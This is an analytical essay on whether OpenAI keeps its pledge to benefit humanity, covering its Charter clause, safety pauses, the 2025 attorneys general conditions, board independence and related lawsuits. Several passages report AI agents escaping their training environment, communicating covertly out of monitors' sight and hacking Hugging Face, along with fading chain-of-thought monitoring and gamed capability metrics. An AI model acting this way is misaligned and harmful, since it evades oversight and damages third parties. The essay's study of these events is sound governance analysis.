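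OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited this clause and the cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure that gave the company the right incentives. The cap no longer exists. The clause is still in the Charter on OpenAI's website, as Not For Private Gain points out, although Euronews (2026) took Altman's April principles to mean that it had been dropped. Altman did leave it out of those principles, and wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" before going further, which predicts collaboration but doesn't promise that OpenAI will stop. OpenAI has said little about how it would apply the clause.

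Several things must be true of the rival before OpenAI has to act, and it could dispute each of them.

| Condition | How OpenAI could deny it | What would undercut the denial |
|---|---|---|
| The rival shares OpenAI's values | It serves its investors or one government | OpenAI has endorsed its principles |
| The rival is careful about safety | It has weakened its safeguards | OpenAI has adopted or praised its methods |
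| The rival is close to AGI | Its chance within two years is below 50% | OpenAI's internal forecasts are higher |
| The rival is ahead of OpenAI | OpenAI is closer | OpenAI's own comparisons show it behind |

Anthropic is an obvious candidate. OpenAI said in its post about the Pentagon that it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and had told the government not to label Anthropic a risk. In September 2026 it said that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). OpenAI would now find it awkward to argue that Anthropic has the wrong values. It could more easily argue that Anthropic falls short on safety, since in the same post it accused unnamed labs of reducing or removing their guardrails.

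A more general obstacle is that each developer tends to regard itself as the safe one. Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can't Fire* that the leading labs are racing largely because they fear each other, and that every chief executive thinks of himself as "the safe pair of hands". If three companies all adopted OpenAI's clause and each judged the other two unsafe, none would ever have to stop.

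The forecast is no easier to check. Suppose OpenAI puts a rival's chance of building AGI within two years at 45%, and the rival succeeds after 18 months. That would not prove the estimate was dishonest or careless, since events with a 45% chance happen almost half the time. By then it would be too late to stop competing. A critic would need evidence of what OpenAI believed beforehand, such as an internal forecast of 60% or a presentation in which OpenAI warned investors that the rival was about to build AGI.

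Altman's prediction that OpenAI would have AGI before 2027 makes it hard for the company to deny that AGI is near. If OpenAI is that close, its strongest competitors are probably not far behind. Whether the clause applies then depends on who is ahead, so OpenAI can avoid triggering it by moving faster, which would worsen the race that the clause was supposed to prevent.

A breach would be clear only if OpenAI acknowledged, at least internally, that a rival met all four conditions and then kept competing. Refusing even to discuss terms with a rival that plausibly met them would be weaker but still significant evidence. OpenAI could make the promise testable by saying now who will judge whether the conditions hold, preferably someone who gains nothing if OpenAI wins.

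### Pauses and proposed limits

Two pauses by OpenAI in 2026 bear on how it treats conditional promises. Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, OpenAI is supposed to stop developing a model once it reaches a "critical" level of dangerous ability. On August 18, after its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that a new model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking. It paused some training and testing and promised new safeguards and an updated framework.

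OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. Not For Private Gain objects that the company had by then classed Astra as critical but had not updated the framework, so it was improvising safeguards it should have written down in advance. This could breach the framework, but to prove it, a critic would have to show that the restarted run was further developing Astra rather than a model below the critical level.

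The second pause came after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was training it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and testing of the most capable models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said it had "a real competitive cost". Eleven days is a modest sacrifice, but OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to pause too, which weakens any later claim that it cannot stop alone.

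During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company described full safety cases, which are rigorous arguments from evidence that a system is safe, as an "aspirational north star". Falling short of an aspiration doesn't break a promise, so this became a testable promise only to the extent that OpenAI turned it into a rule.

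Anthropic made a firmer commitment in October after similar incidents with its own models. Herbst reports that it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring "reliably catch" such behaviour. "Reliably" is as vague as anything in OpenAI's clause about rivals, but Anthropic keeps the internet off until it shows that its monitoring works, whereas OpenAI carries on competing until somebody shows that the trigger has been met. An outsider can also observe a breach more easily, because an evaluation either had internet access or did not.

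In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits for the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI labs would agree how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. A lab could pass each threshold only after demonstrating that its safeguards were good enough, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The two men wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. This is a real shift in their stated position, because some years earlier, in *Governance of superintelligence*, they and Sutskever had called stopping its creation "unintuitively risky and difficult".

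The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's internet rule does, but it lacks almost everything else needed to test for a breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The education writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the idea of changing limits, since a lorry with better brakes can safely have a higher speed limit. But someone has to set each limit before developers reach it.

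OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model assigned probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to the n words that came next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gave each correct word a probability of one in eight would score 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum score, and a lab would have to prove its safeguards before going below it.

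A number like this would make a breach much easier to prove, but it may limit the wrong thing. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. If the agreement barred perplexity below 6, a lab could comply by holding its model at 6.1 and still defeat the agreement's purpose by using reinforcement learning to make the model far better at hacking or research.

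Competition law may also prevent developers from agreeing to slow down. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow AI down (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would require an exemption from competition law, and Altman that OpenAI would not wait for one. The law could also block the promise to help a rival, since it is meant to prevent companies from agreeing to stop competing. A court order would be a good excuse for not making such a deal, but it would not stop OpenAI from pausing by itself, as it has done twice.

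The proposal does contain one usable standard. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on its main monitoring method, reading a model's written reasoning, was "progressively diminishing". If OpenAI concluded that it could no longer monitor its strongest models by any method, and kept making them more capable, it would be doing something Altman and Brockman said they would avoid even if that meant never building superintelligence.

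## If the pledge is about how decisions are made: the attorneys general's conditions

Several of OpenAI's announced limits depend on its own judgement. The company decides whether a rival is close to AGI and whether its own safeguards are good enough to continue. On the procedural reading, the pledge is about how a developer makes such judgements. OpenAI has accepted more rules about how it makes decisions than Anthropic or Google, mostly because two state attorneys general insisted on them.

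### The procedural test

A developer keeps its pledge if the right body makes each important decision, considers only the permitted grounds, and discloses what the developer promised to disclose. If any of these doesn't happen, the developer breaks the pledge, even if the decision turns out well.

A judge who imprisons a guilty man without the jury trial he was entitled to has wronged him, even if any jury would have convicted. Similarly, OpenAI's executives would break the pledge by releasing a model that the Safety and Security Committee had ordered them to hold back, even if the model never hurt anyone. If the committee had instead examined the model carefully, thought only about the mission and approved it, and a user later poisoned someone with the model's help, there would be a breach on the Pareto reading but not on this one.

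The main difficulty in applying this test is getting access to the grounds for a decision, which usually show up only in minutes, emails or testimony. By contrast, anyone can see that a promised report has not appeared.

The test also requires someone to say which bodies, grounds and disclosures the developer owes. Altman's phrase "democratic processes" doesn't. The 2025 conditions do.

### How the conditions came about

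Before the restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit managed the business directly. Not For Private Gain, a letter about the restructuring, identified two features that made the mission enforceable: the for-profit company had agreed by contract to put the mission and the Charter first, and the nonprofit's board fully controlled the company's management. The attorneys general have authority over that board's decisions, so they could in principle question almost anything the business did.

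On October 9, 2024, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review after news that OpenAI planned to change this structure, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Under the plan OpenAI announced that December, a new PBC would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science.

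According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to secure more investment. The company's lawyers told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that "many potential investors" had declined to invest because of OpenAI's unusual governance, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. If a developer needs tens of billions of dollars to stay at the frontier, a nonprofit that deters investors might end up controlling a company with little influence.

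The critics replied that OpenAI was confusing its mission with its business. Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote to both attorneys general in April, on behalf of legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, that OpenAI is trying to build AGI "but building AGI is not its mission". The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it. A charity that paid for clinics and schools while somebody else controlled the technology would do good without fulfilling that mission.

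In May 2025 OpenAI revised the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the revision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. SoftBank had invested $30 billion, with the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring did not go ahead, and its finance chief said of the revision that "nothing has really changed". *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* cites this remark as a sign that nonprofit control would exist mainly in name. But SoftBank may have cared more about the caps on investors' profits, which the revised plan still removed.

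The negotiations ended when OpenAI signed its agreement with California on October 27, 2025, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day. Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three arrangements shows what the officials won back.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
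| Does the nonprofit control the business? | Yes, it manages the business | No | It approves safety decisions and appoints the directors |
| Can the attorneys general oversee the business? | Yes, through the nonprofit | No | Yes, through the nonprofit's powers and the conditions |
| Must most directors be independent? | Yes | No requirement | Yes |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No |

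Not For Private Gain concluded that the outcome was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the first proposal. Its main criticisms were of the last row and the first row's narrow scope. A decision about lobbying, for example, can set the company's profits against the public's interest without counting as a matter of safety or security.

Shareholders can also dismiss the PBC's directors by a two-thirds vote, as well as the Foundation acting alone. Shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and they would find it difficult to remove anyone the Foundation wanted to keep. The Foundation received 26% of the shares and Microsoft owned 27%, according to Fortune. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it, so it would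 fail without Microsoft's votes.

### What would show a breach

OpenAI and California must both consent in writing to end their agreement, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. This makes the conditions firmer than the Charter or Altman's principles, but some conditions are much easier to check than others.

| Condition | What would show a breach | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
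| The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit | Their certificates of incorporation state different missions | Anyone |
| On safety and security, the PBC's directors consider only the mission | Minutes, emails or testimony show that they weighed revenue or the share price | Insiders, courts and investigators |
| The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The company releases a model against the committee's order | The committee, and the public if a member speaks out |
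| Within a year, a second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | There are fewer than two such directors in late October 2026 | Anyone |
| Most of the PBC's directors are independent | Half or more are employees, or have ties that the board could not honestly overlook | Anyone, for the ties that are public |
| The PBC publishes a report on its progress at least once a year | A year passes without a report | Anyone |
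| OpenAI's leaders are available to meet California's attorney general | They refuse to meet, or keep postponing | The attorney general |
| The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before consenting to major changes | It consents sooner, or gives no notice | The attorney general |

The last two conditions are weaker than they look. Senior people from the PBC must be available to meet the attorney general every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year, but OpenAI would not be in breach if the attorney general never asked for a meeting. The notice period covers a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's special voting rights, and a move of either headquarters out of California. It gives the attorney general three weeks to study the change and, if necessary, go to court, but not the power to veto it.

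Nobody has reported a breach of either condition. In a point-by-point assessment published in September 2026, Not For Private Gain presumed that OpenAI was complying with both. But the meetings are private, and no known event had required notice.

The condition about the mission has led to a dispute over OpenAI's tax forms. Fortune found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement on them six times in nine filings, and that the latest version doesn't mention safety. Critics see this as a retreat. OpenAI said it had rephrased its mission and planned to achieve it mainly by "attempting to build safe AGI". The condition protects the wording in the certificates of incorporation, and nobody has reported a change there, so the tax form does not breach it. But when Delaware's attorney general, who approved the restructuring, announced the outcome of the review, the announcement described the mission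 as including the "safe development" of the technology. OpenAI would contradict that description if it argued that safety was not part of its mission.

### The missing annual report

The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, so the first of the reports required "at least annually" was arguably due by October 28, 2026. Not For Private Gain noted in September that OpenAI had not yet published one, and OpenAI still seems not to have done so by early December. The Foundation's updates on its grants do not count, because the report has to come from the PBC.

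OpenAI could answer that "annually" means once in each calendar year, which would give it until December 31. That is a fair reading of a loosely worded promise. If OpenAI hasn't published a report by then, it will be hard to find any reading of the condition that it has met. The breach would be minor and easy to repair, but it would be one of the few that anyone could prove without a subpoena. A report that only listed new products would meet the deadline, but it would hardly "demonstrate" progress towards the mission, as the condition requires. Anthropic has already published a public benefit report for 2026.

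### The committee and its staff

The best evidence that the new arrangements work comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

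A committee that existed only on paper would probably have had no delays to report. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A two-day delay to finish paperwork would be much weaker evidence of the committee's independence than a three-month delay that let a competitor launch first. The committee was also already at work in September 2024, so one or both delays might predate the restructuring.

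Doubts about the committee's capacity are more serious than doubts about its powers. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff to help them oversee the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants. As of September, the nonprofit had no chief executive either. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, which the nonprofit is not supposed to carry out, but he did not mention the nonprofit's role in supervising the PBC.

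The shortage of staff less clearly breaches a condition. *OpenAI Report Card*, a set of grades that critics published a year after the agreement, says the Foundation is required to staff the committee properly. But the agreement's text only obliges the PBC to supply, free of charge, the people and resources that the nonprofit "reasonably requires", with the nonprofit's board deciding any disagreement. To show a breach, a critic would have to find a request that the PBC refused. If the nonprofit never asked, the complaint should be against its own directors, who owe the mission a duty of care.

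### Two boards with nearly the same members

Directors who sit on both boards have to supervise themselves, and their duties to the nonprofit and to the PBC can conflict. The attorneys general dealt with this partly by requiring annual training on both sets of duties, which the PBC's own compliance officer provides with outside lawyers. They also required a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board.

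OpenAI filled that place on September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. California's text calls for a "current" nonprofit director, which, read strictly, could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025. But Delaware's description has no such restriction, and a newcomer is likely to be more independent, so the condition is best regarded as met.

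*OpenAI Report Card* gave OpenAI credit for the minimum "but not the intent", and suspected that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move during an uproar over safety. The timing makes that suspicion understandable, but Christiano is an awkward choice for public relations because he wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee, where expertise matters more than it does on a board that mostly approves grants. He asked the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and his own appointment should be judged the same way.

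The appointment hardly changes the balance of votes on the full board. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors now sit only there, and the other nine also make up the PBC's board. If the two wanted to dismiss a PBC director for ignoring the mission, a simple majority would take six votes, at least four of them from the PBC's own directors. The Foundation's strongest power therefore depends on directors voting to remove a colleague or themselves.

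### Who counts as independent

The agreement defines an independent director as someone who is not an employee or manager and who, "in the determination of the PBC Board", has no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. OpenAI easily meets the first condition because Altman is the only employee on the board, but the directors judge one another on the second.

Criticism of this definition appeared in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* as soon as the agreement was public. Not For Private Gain rates the condition "potentially noncompliant" because a majority of the directors have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the same industry. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Taylor's company, Sierra, is an OpenAI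 partner, and that another director, Adam D'Angelo, owns shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in companies that do business with OpenAI, but this does not affect the count of independent directors because nobody classes him as one.

With nine directors, the PBC needs five independent ones. Eight are not employees, so OpenAI would fall short if four of them had disqualifying ties. Some ties are more worrying than others. A bank that buys ChatGPT for its staff wants a good product at a low price, so its chief executive has little reason to rush a dangerous model to market. Someone who owns part of a supplier gains when OpenAI spends more, which is likely if OpenAI grows faster. To prove a breach, a critic would probably have to show that the board ignored a tie like that or never seriously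 considered it. OpenAI could make its compliance much easier to judge by publishing its standard for independence and naming the directors it considers independent.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test

The hardest test so far of the condition that safety decisions be based only on the mission came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

According to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction from OpenAI's disclosures and news reports, agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since May 12. On June 27 OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. Its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning was not running on the evaluations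 involved. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and OpenAI did not realize for a week that its own models were responsible.

California investigated OpenAI and subpoenaed it in September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued both the Foundation and the PBC in November (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used an environment with known weaknesses to test models it knew were dangerous. The claims rest on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws.

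Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the condition about safety decisions. The events show poor judgement, but that alone is not a breach, because the condition forbids money as a ground for these decisions. Engineers who restarted a test because they wrongly thought they had fixed the problem were careless, but they did not act for money. In addition, the condition binds directors, and it is not known whether any director took part in the decision to resume. Evidence of a breach might be a message in which a director urged staff to restart the tests so that a model would be ready before a funding round.

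If the directors knew nothing, the question is whether the committee did. Its job is to oversee the company's "safety and security processes and practices", and agents had been communicating without permission for two months. Either nobody told the committee, which would suggest that the company was not keeping its supervisor informed, or the committee knew and let the tests continue. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the investigation. The committee is the right body to do this, but if it made mistakes, it would be investigating its own conduct.

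OpenAI has also not published how it interprets "safety and security", so the public cannot tell which decisions the condition covers. For example, it is unclear whether the directors had to ignore money when considering the restart of an internal test or the contract with the Pentagon.

### Criticism of the safety frameworks

A part-time committee can't examine every experiment, so it depends on written rules for when staff must stop and what they must report. OpenAI promises to review its main set of rules, the Preparedness Framework, at least once a year. By September 2026, it had not updated the framework for 17 months. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the framework does not mention OpenAI's current structure of two organizations or the committee's power to halt a release.

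In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it "watered-down". It lacks the older framework's rule about stopping at a critical level of danger, and it applies mostly to models released to outsiders, while the older one also covers models that only OpenAI's staff use. The older framework commits OpenAI to work with outside testers, but under the newer one the company "may" ask for their input. Breaking the newer framework can lead to penalties under California's AI safety law, while the older one's stricter promises depend mostly on OpenAI's word and on the committee.

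The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including assessments of the danger of losing control of its models, but did not publish them for its latest releases (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If so, OpenAI broke its pledge on the procedural reading, whether or not those models were safe. *OpenAI Report Card* also criticizes OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams. It says in one place that this happened after the restructuring and in another that it took about two years, so OpenAI probably dissolved at least some of the teams before the conditions existed.

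OpenAI has responded more with new measures than with a rebuttal. It has promised to update the Preparedness Framework and urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with independent audits and shutdown controls. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure site on its premises. The rules for these assessors cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

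This could make up for some of what the committee lacks. Outside experts working inside the company would be more likely than a part-time director to notice agents exchanging messages. But the committee would benefit only if it received the experts' findings before approving a model, and if the experts were free to publish findings that OpenAI disliked. An unflattering report published by one of them would be good evidence that they had that freedom.

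### Anthropic's trust and Google's lack of one

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust avoids the problem of the overlapping boards because it is independent of the company. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined the trustees in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

But the Trust has power over who sits on the board, whereas OpenAI's committee can stop the release of a particular model. If Anthropic's management were about to release a dangerous model, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to stop it, or replace the directors. Anthropic's directors are also allowed to weigh stockholders' interests in every decision, including those about safety, so evidence that they considered money would not show a breach.

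Anthropic's share sale has added another centre of power. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and asks who can actually refuse when commercial interests and the mission conflict. On paper, the Trust can, through the directors it appoints. Members of the public who bought shares in November cannot outvote the founders or choose most of the board. This should protect the company from impatient investors, but it also leaves the public with little say if the founders and trustees agree on something that harms the public.

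Anthropic would breach its procedural promises if it filled the Trust's seats on the board with people the trustees had not chosen, or if a trustee secretly owned shares in the company. Outsiders could detect the first breach fairly easily, since a listed company has to disclose its directors. But no attorney general negotiated these arrangements, and none receives notice before Anthropic changes them.

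Google has no comparable body. When it removed its list of forbidden weapons work in 2025, nobody outside Alphabet's ordinary chain of command had to approve the change, so the company had no procedure to violate. On the procedural reading, Google has the fewest breaches of the three companies because it promised the least, and that is a good reason not to rank them by number of breaches.

### Whether structure changes anything

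Lévesque's report casts doubt on how much these conditions matter. Its conclusion, announced in early November in *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), is that corporate structure alone does not make AI companies live up to their missions, and that arrangements meant to balance profit with wider responsibilities "cannot withstand financial pressure". The full report adds that all three developers started from the idea that AI is too important to leave to corporate incentives.

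OpenAI's own history is the best example of a governance structure failing under pressure. On November 17, 2023, its nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees and investors directed most of their anger at the board. Four days later, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

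AI companies' unusual structures weaken shareholders, but a chapter of the *Harvard Law Review*, *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, suggests that the greater threat to a private AI company's mission may come from others in the American technology industry. Staff can put pressure on a company without a vote because they can leave for a competitor. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later argued that even well-intentioned self-regulation will be unenforceable without outside oversight (TIME).

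One good reply to Lévesque is that investors have behaved as if structure mattered. By OpenAI's account, many of them refused to invest because of its governance, and SoftBank made a third of its $30 billion investment depend on changing it. Investors do not usually demand the removal of a rule that has no effect. They were surely objecting in part to the cap on their profits, but the cap was also part of the structure.

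The attorneys general provide an even better reply. They could intervene only because OpenAI was a charity, and between December 2024 and October 2025 their intervention turned a nonprofit without control into one that can halt a release. No official could have done the same when Google rewrote its principles. OpenAI's structure worked here by giving an outsider the right to object. This fits Toner and McCauley's argument and is compatible with Lévesque's, which is only that structure alone is not enough.

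It is also hard to learn much from comparing three companies that compete for the same customers, engineers and capital. Their conduct has differed in at least one important case. Anthropic gave up the Pentagon's business rather than drop its two limits, while Google had dropped its own list a year earlier. But this is weak evidence for Anthropic's structure, because nothing on the public record shows that the Trust had any part in the refusal, and Amodei might have made the same choice as head of an ordinary company.

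Better evidence would be a case in which one of these bodies overruled management and the company lost something significant as a result. Kolter's two delays may be such cases, and OpenAI could show that they are by disclosing how long the delays lasted and what the company lost because of them.

OpenAI's planned share sale will be another test. Lévesque expects public listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission above profit, but also to give shareholder activists new openings and subject the companies to stricter disclosure rules. Governance Intelligence describes a related trade-off from a paper on directors who are insulated from investors. If investors can still override these directors, the investors are safer, but the directors may be less effective at pursuing AI safety. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm before the sale that the Foundation will keep its power to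 appoint directors and that the committee will keep its approval right. If the sale required reducing the Foundation's special voting rights, the attorney general would have to receive notice at least 21 days before the Foundation agreed. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is less protected, because OpenAI must send the attorney general any important amendment promptly, but possibly only after it has taken effect.

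## What lawsuits over the pledge have and have not decided

The 2025 conditions require OpenAI to give California's attorney general advance notice of certain changes, but he would have to go to court to stop one. Almost no one else could sue over the pledge itself.

### Who can sue

The people a charity exists to help usually can't sue it for neglecting its purpose. If they could, anyone could sue the OpenAI Foundation, because it exists to benefit all of humanity.

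In a January 2026 ruling, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, reviewed who can enforce a charitable trust in California, which is property that its holder must use for a public purpose (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). Until 1964, only the attorney general could. The state's supreme court then extended the right to people with a "special interest" in the trust, such as its trustees, but still excluded the general public to protect charities from harassing lawsuits.

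Gonzalez Rogers concluded that donors who create a trust can enforce it too. She cited a case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The university took the money but did not hire anyone qualified, and a court let the donor sue. OpenAI objected that Musk had given his money through intermediaries, which owned it once they received it. The judge replied that this argument would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. But a gift for a charity's "general purposes" does not create a trust, so someone who sent OpenAI $50 in 2016 without attaching any terms would have nothing to enforce.

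OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, and the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter allows only shareholders to sue over the directors' duty to balance profit with other interests. Directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit, so the translator who lost her work could not sue them for neglecting humanity. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares trade on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million.

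OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly yet. At its May 2026 valuation of about $852 billion, the 2% stake needed to sue was worth $17 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft both own more than that, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors would be among the defendants, and Microsoft has little reason to object if OpenAI puts too much weight on profit. After a public share sale, 200 people with $10,000 of stock each could sue together. Anthropic's shareholders can already do this, because the company has been listed since November.

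They would probably lose. Under the statute, directors satisfy their duty if a decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of sound judgement would approve it. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), which also represented OpenAI against Musk, described how a Delaware court applied this rule in July. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash and accepted a rescue that could give two of its lenders 85% of the company. Other shareholders complained that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better offer. The court dismissed the complaint because the shareholders had to show that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three of the interests they must balance, and the complaint covered only the shareholders' own interests.

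Taken literally, this would protect a board that studied profits carefully but never thought about humanity. Morrison Foerster noted that directors might be able to defend themselves by showing they had considered any one of the three interests. A later court might not go that far, because the MPower shareholders had hardly mentioned the company's public benefit. But a shareholder trying to prove that Anthropic's board had neglected its mission would need good evidence of what the directors discussed, probably from board minutes.

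| Claim | Who can bring it | Developers it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of a charity's purpose | An attorney general, a trustee, a donor who attached terms, or someone else with a special interest | OpenAI, through the Foundation |
| Failure to balance profit with other interests | Shareholders with 2% of the company, or $2 million of shares if it is listed | OpenAI Group and Anthropic |
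| Deceptive statements, or a danger to the public | A state attorney general | All three |
| Injury by a product | The injured person or their family | All three |

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the main one that depended on the pledge to benefit humanity. OpenAI also faces claims about deception, danger, injury and copyright, but these would be just as strong against a company that had made no such pledge.

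### What Musk claimed

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He sued in August 2024, alleging that Altman and Greg Brockman had turned a charity into a closed, profit-making company and enriched themselves. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and $150 billion to go to a charitable trust.

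Much depended on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers called this a "toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). Musk had emails from the founders but no contract or gift document setting out terms, according to Courthouse News. The judge nevertheless agreed that "significant and irreparable harm" occurs when the public's money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit, according to Local News Matters. Fortune (2025) reported that she would have been inclined to stop the restructuring if a trust clearly existed.

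OpenAI then argued that Musk's purpose was too general to enforce because he had simply supported its mission. In January 2026 the judge refused to end the case on that ground. She wrote that charitable purposes can be broad, and that a gift to a hospital "to support medical research" creates a trust even though research hospitals already do medical research. She left for trial the factual question of whether Musk had attached terms to his gifts.

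This ruling is encouraging for anyone who hopes to enforce a broad charitable purpose, but the judge did not decide that "benefits all of humanity" is definite enough. Musk relied on two narrower terms: that OpenAI would be open source, meaning anyone could use its technology, and that it would remain a nonprofit. His case therefore depended on whether OpenAI kept those terms, not on whether its products helped or harmed people.

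### The evidence about the mission

The founders' early messages show that they meant the pledge as more than a slogan. In 2015 they agreed that a foundation would own the technology, which would be "used for the good of the world". By 2017 they feared that donations could never pay for AGI. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would be its "cash cow", while the others seemed to prefer a for-profit affiliate. That September Musk threatened to stop his funding unless they committed to the nonprofit. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

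Brockman's private notes from that autumn are less enthusiastic. He wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". (A B corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", but also that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

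Brockman's notes are mainly evidence of insincerity, which is a different wrong from breaking a pledge. The judge discussed them as possible proof of fraud because they bear on whether he believed what he was telling Musk.

OpenAI's handling of the nonprofit's property is more relevant to the pledge. In 2019 it created a for-profit company and moved all the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022, nearly three years before OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would give up control. One objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control".

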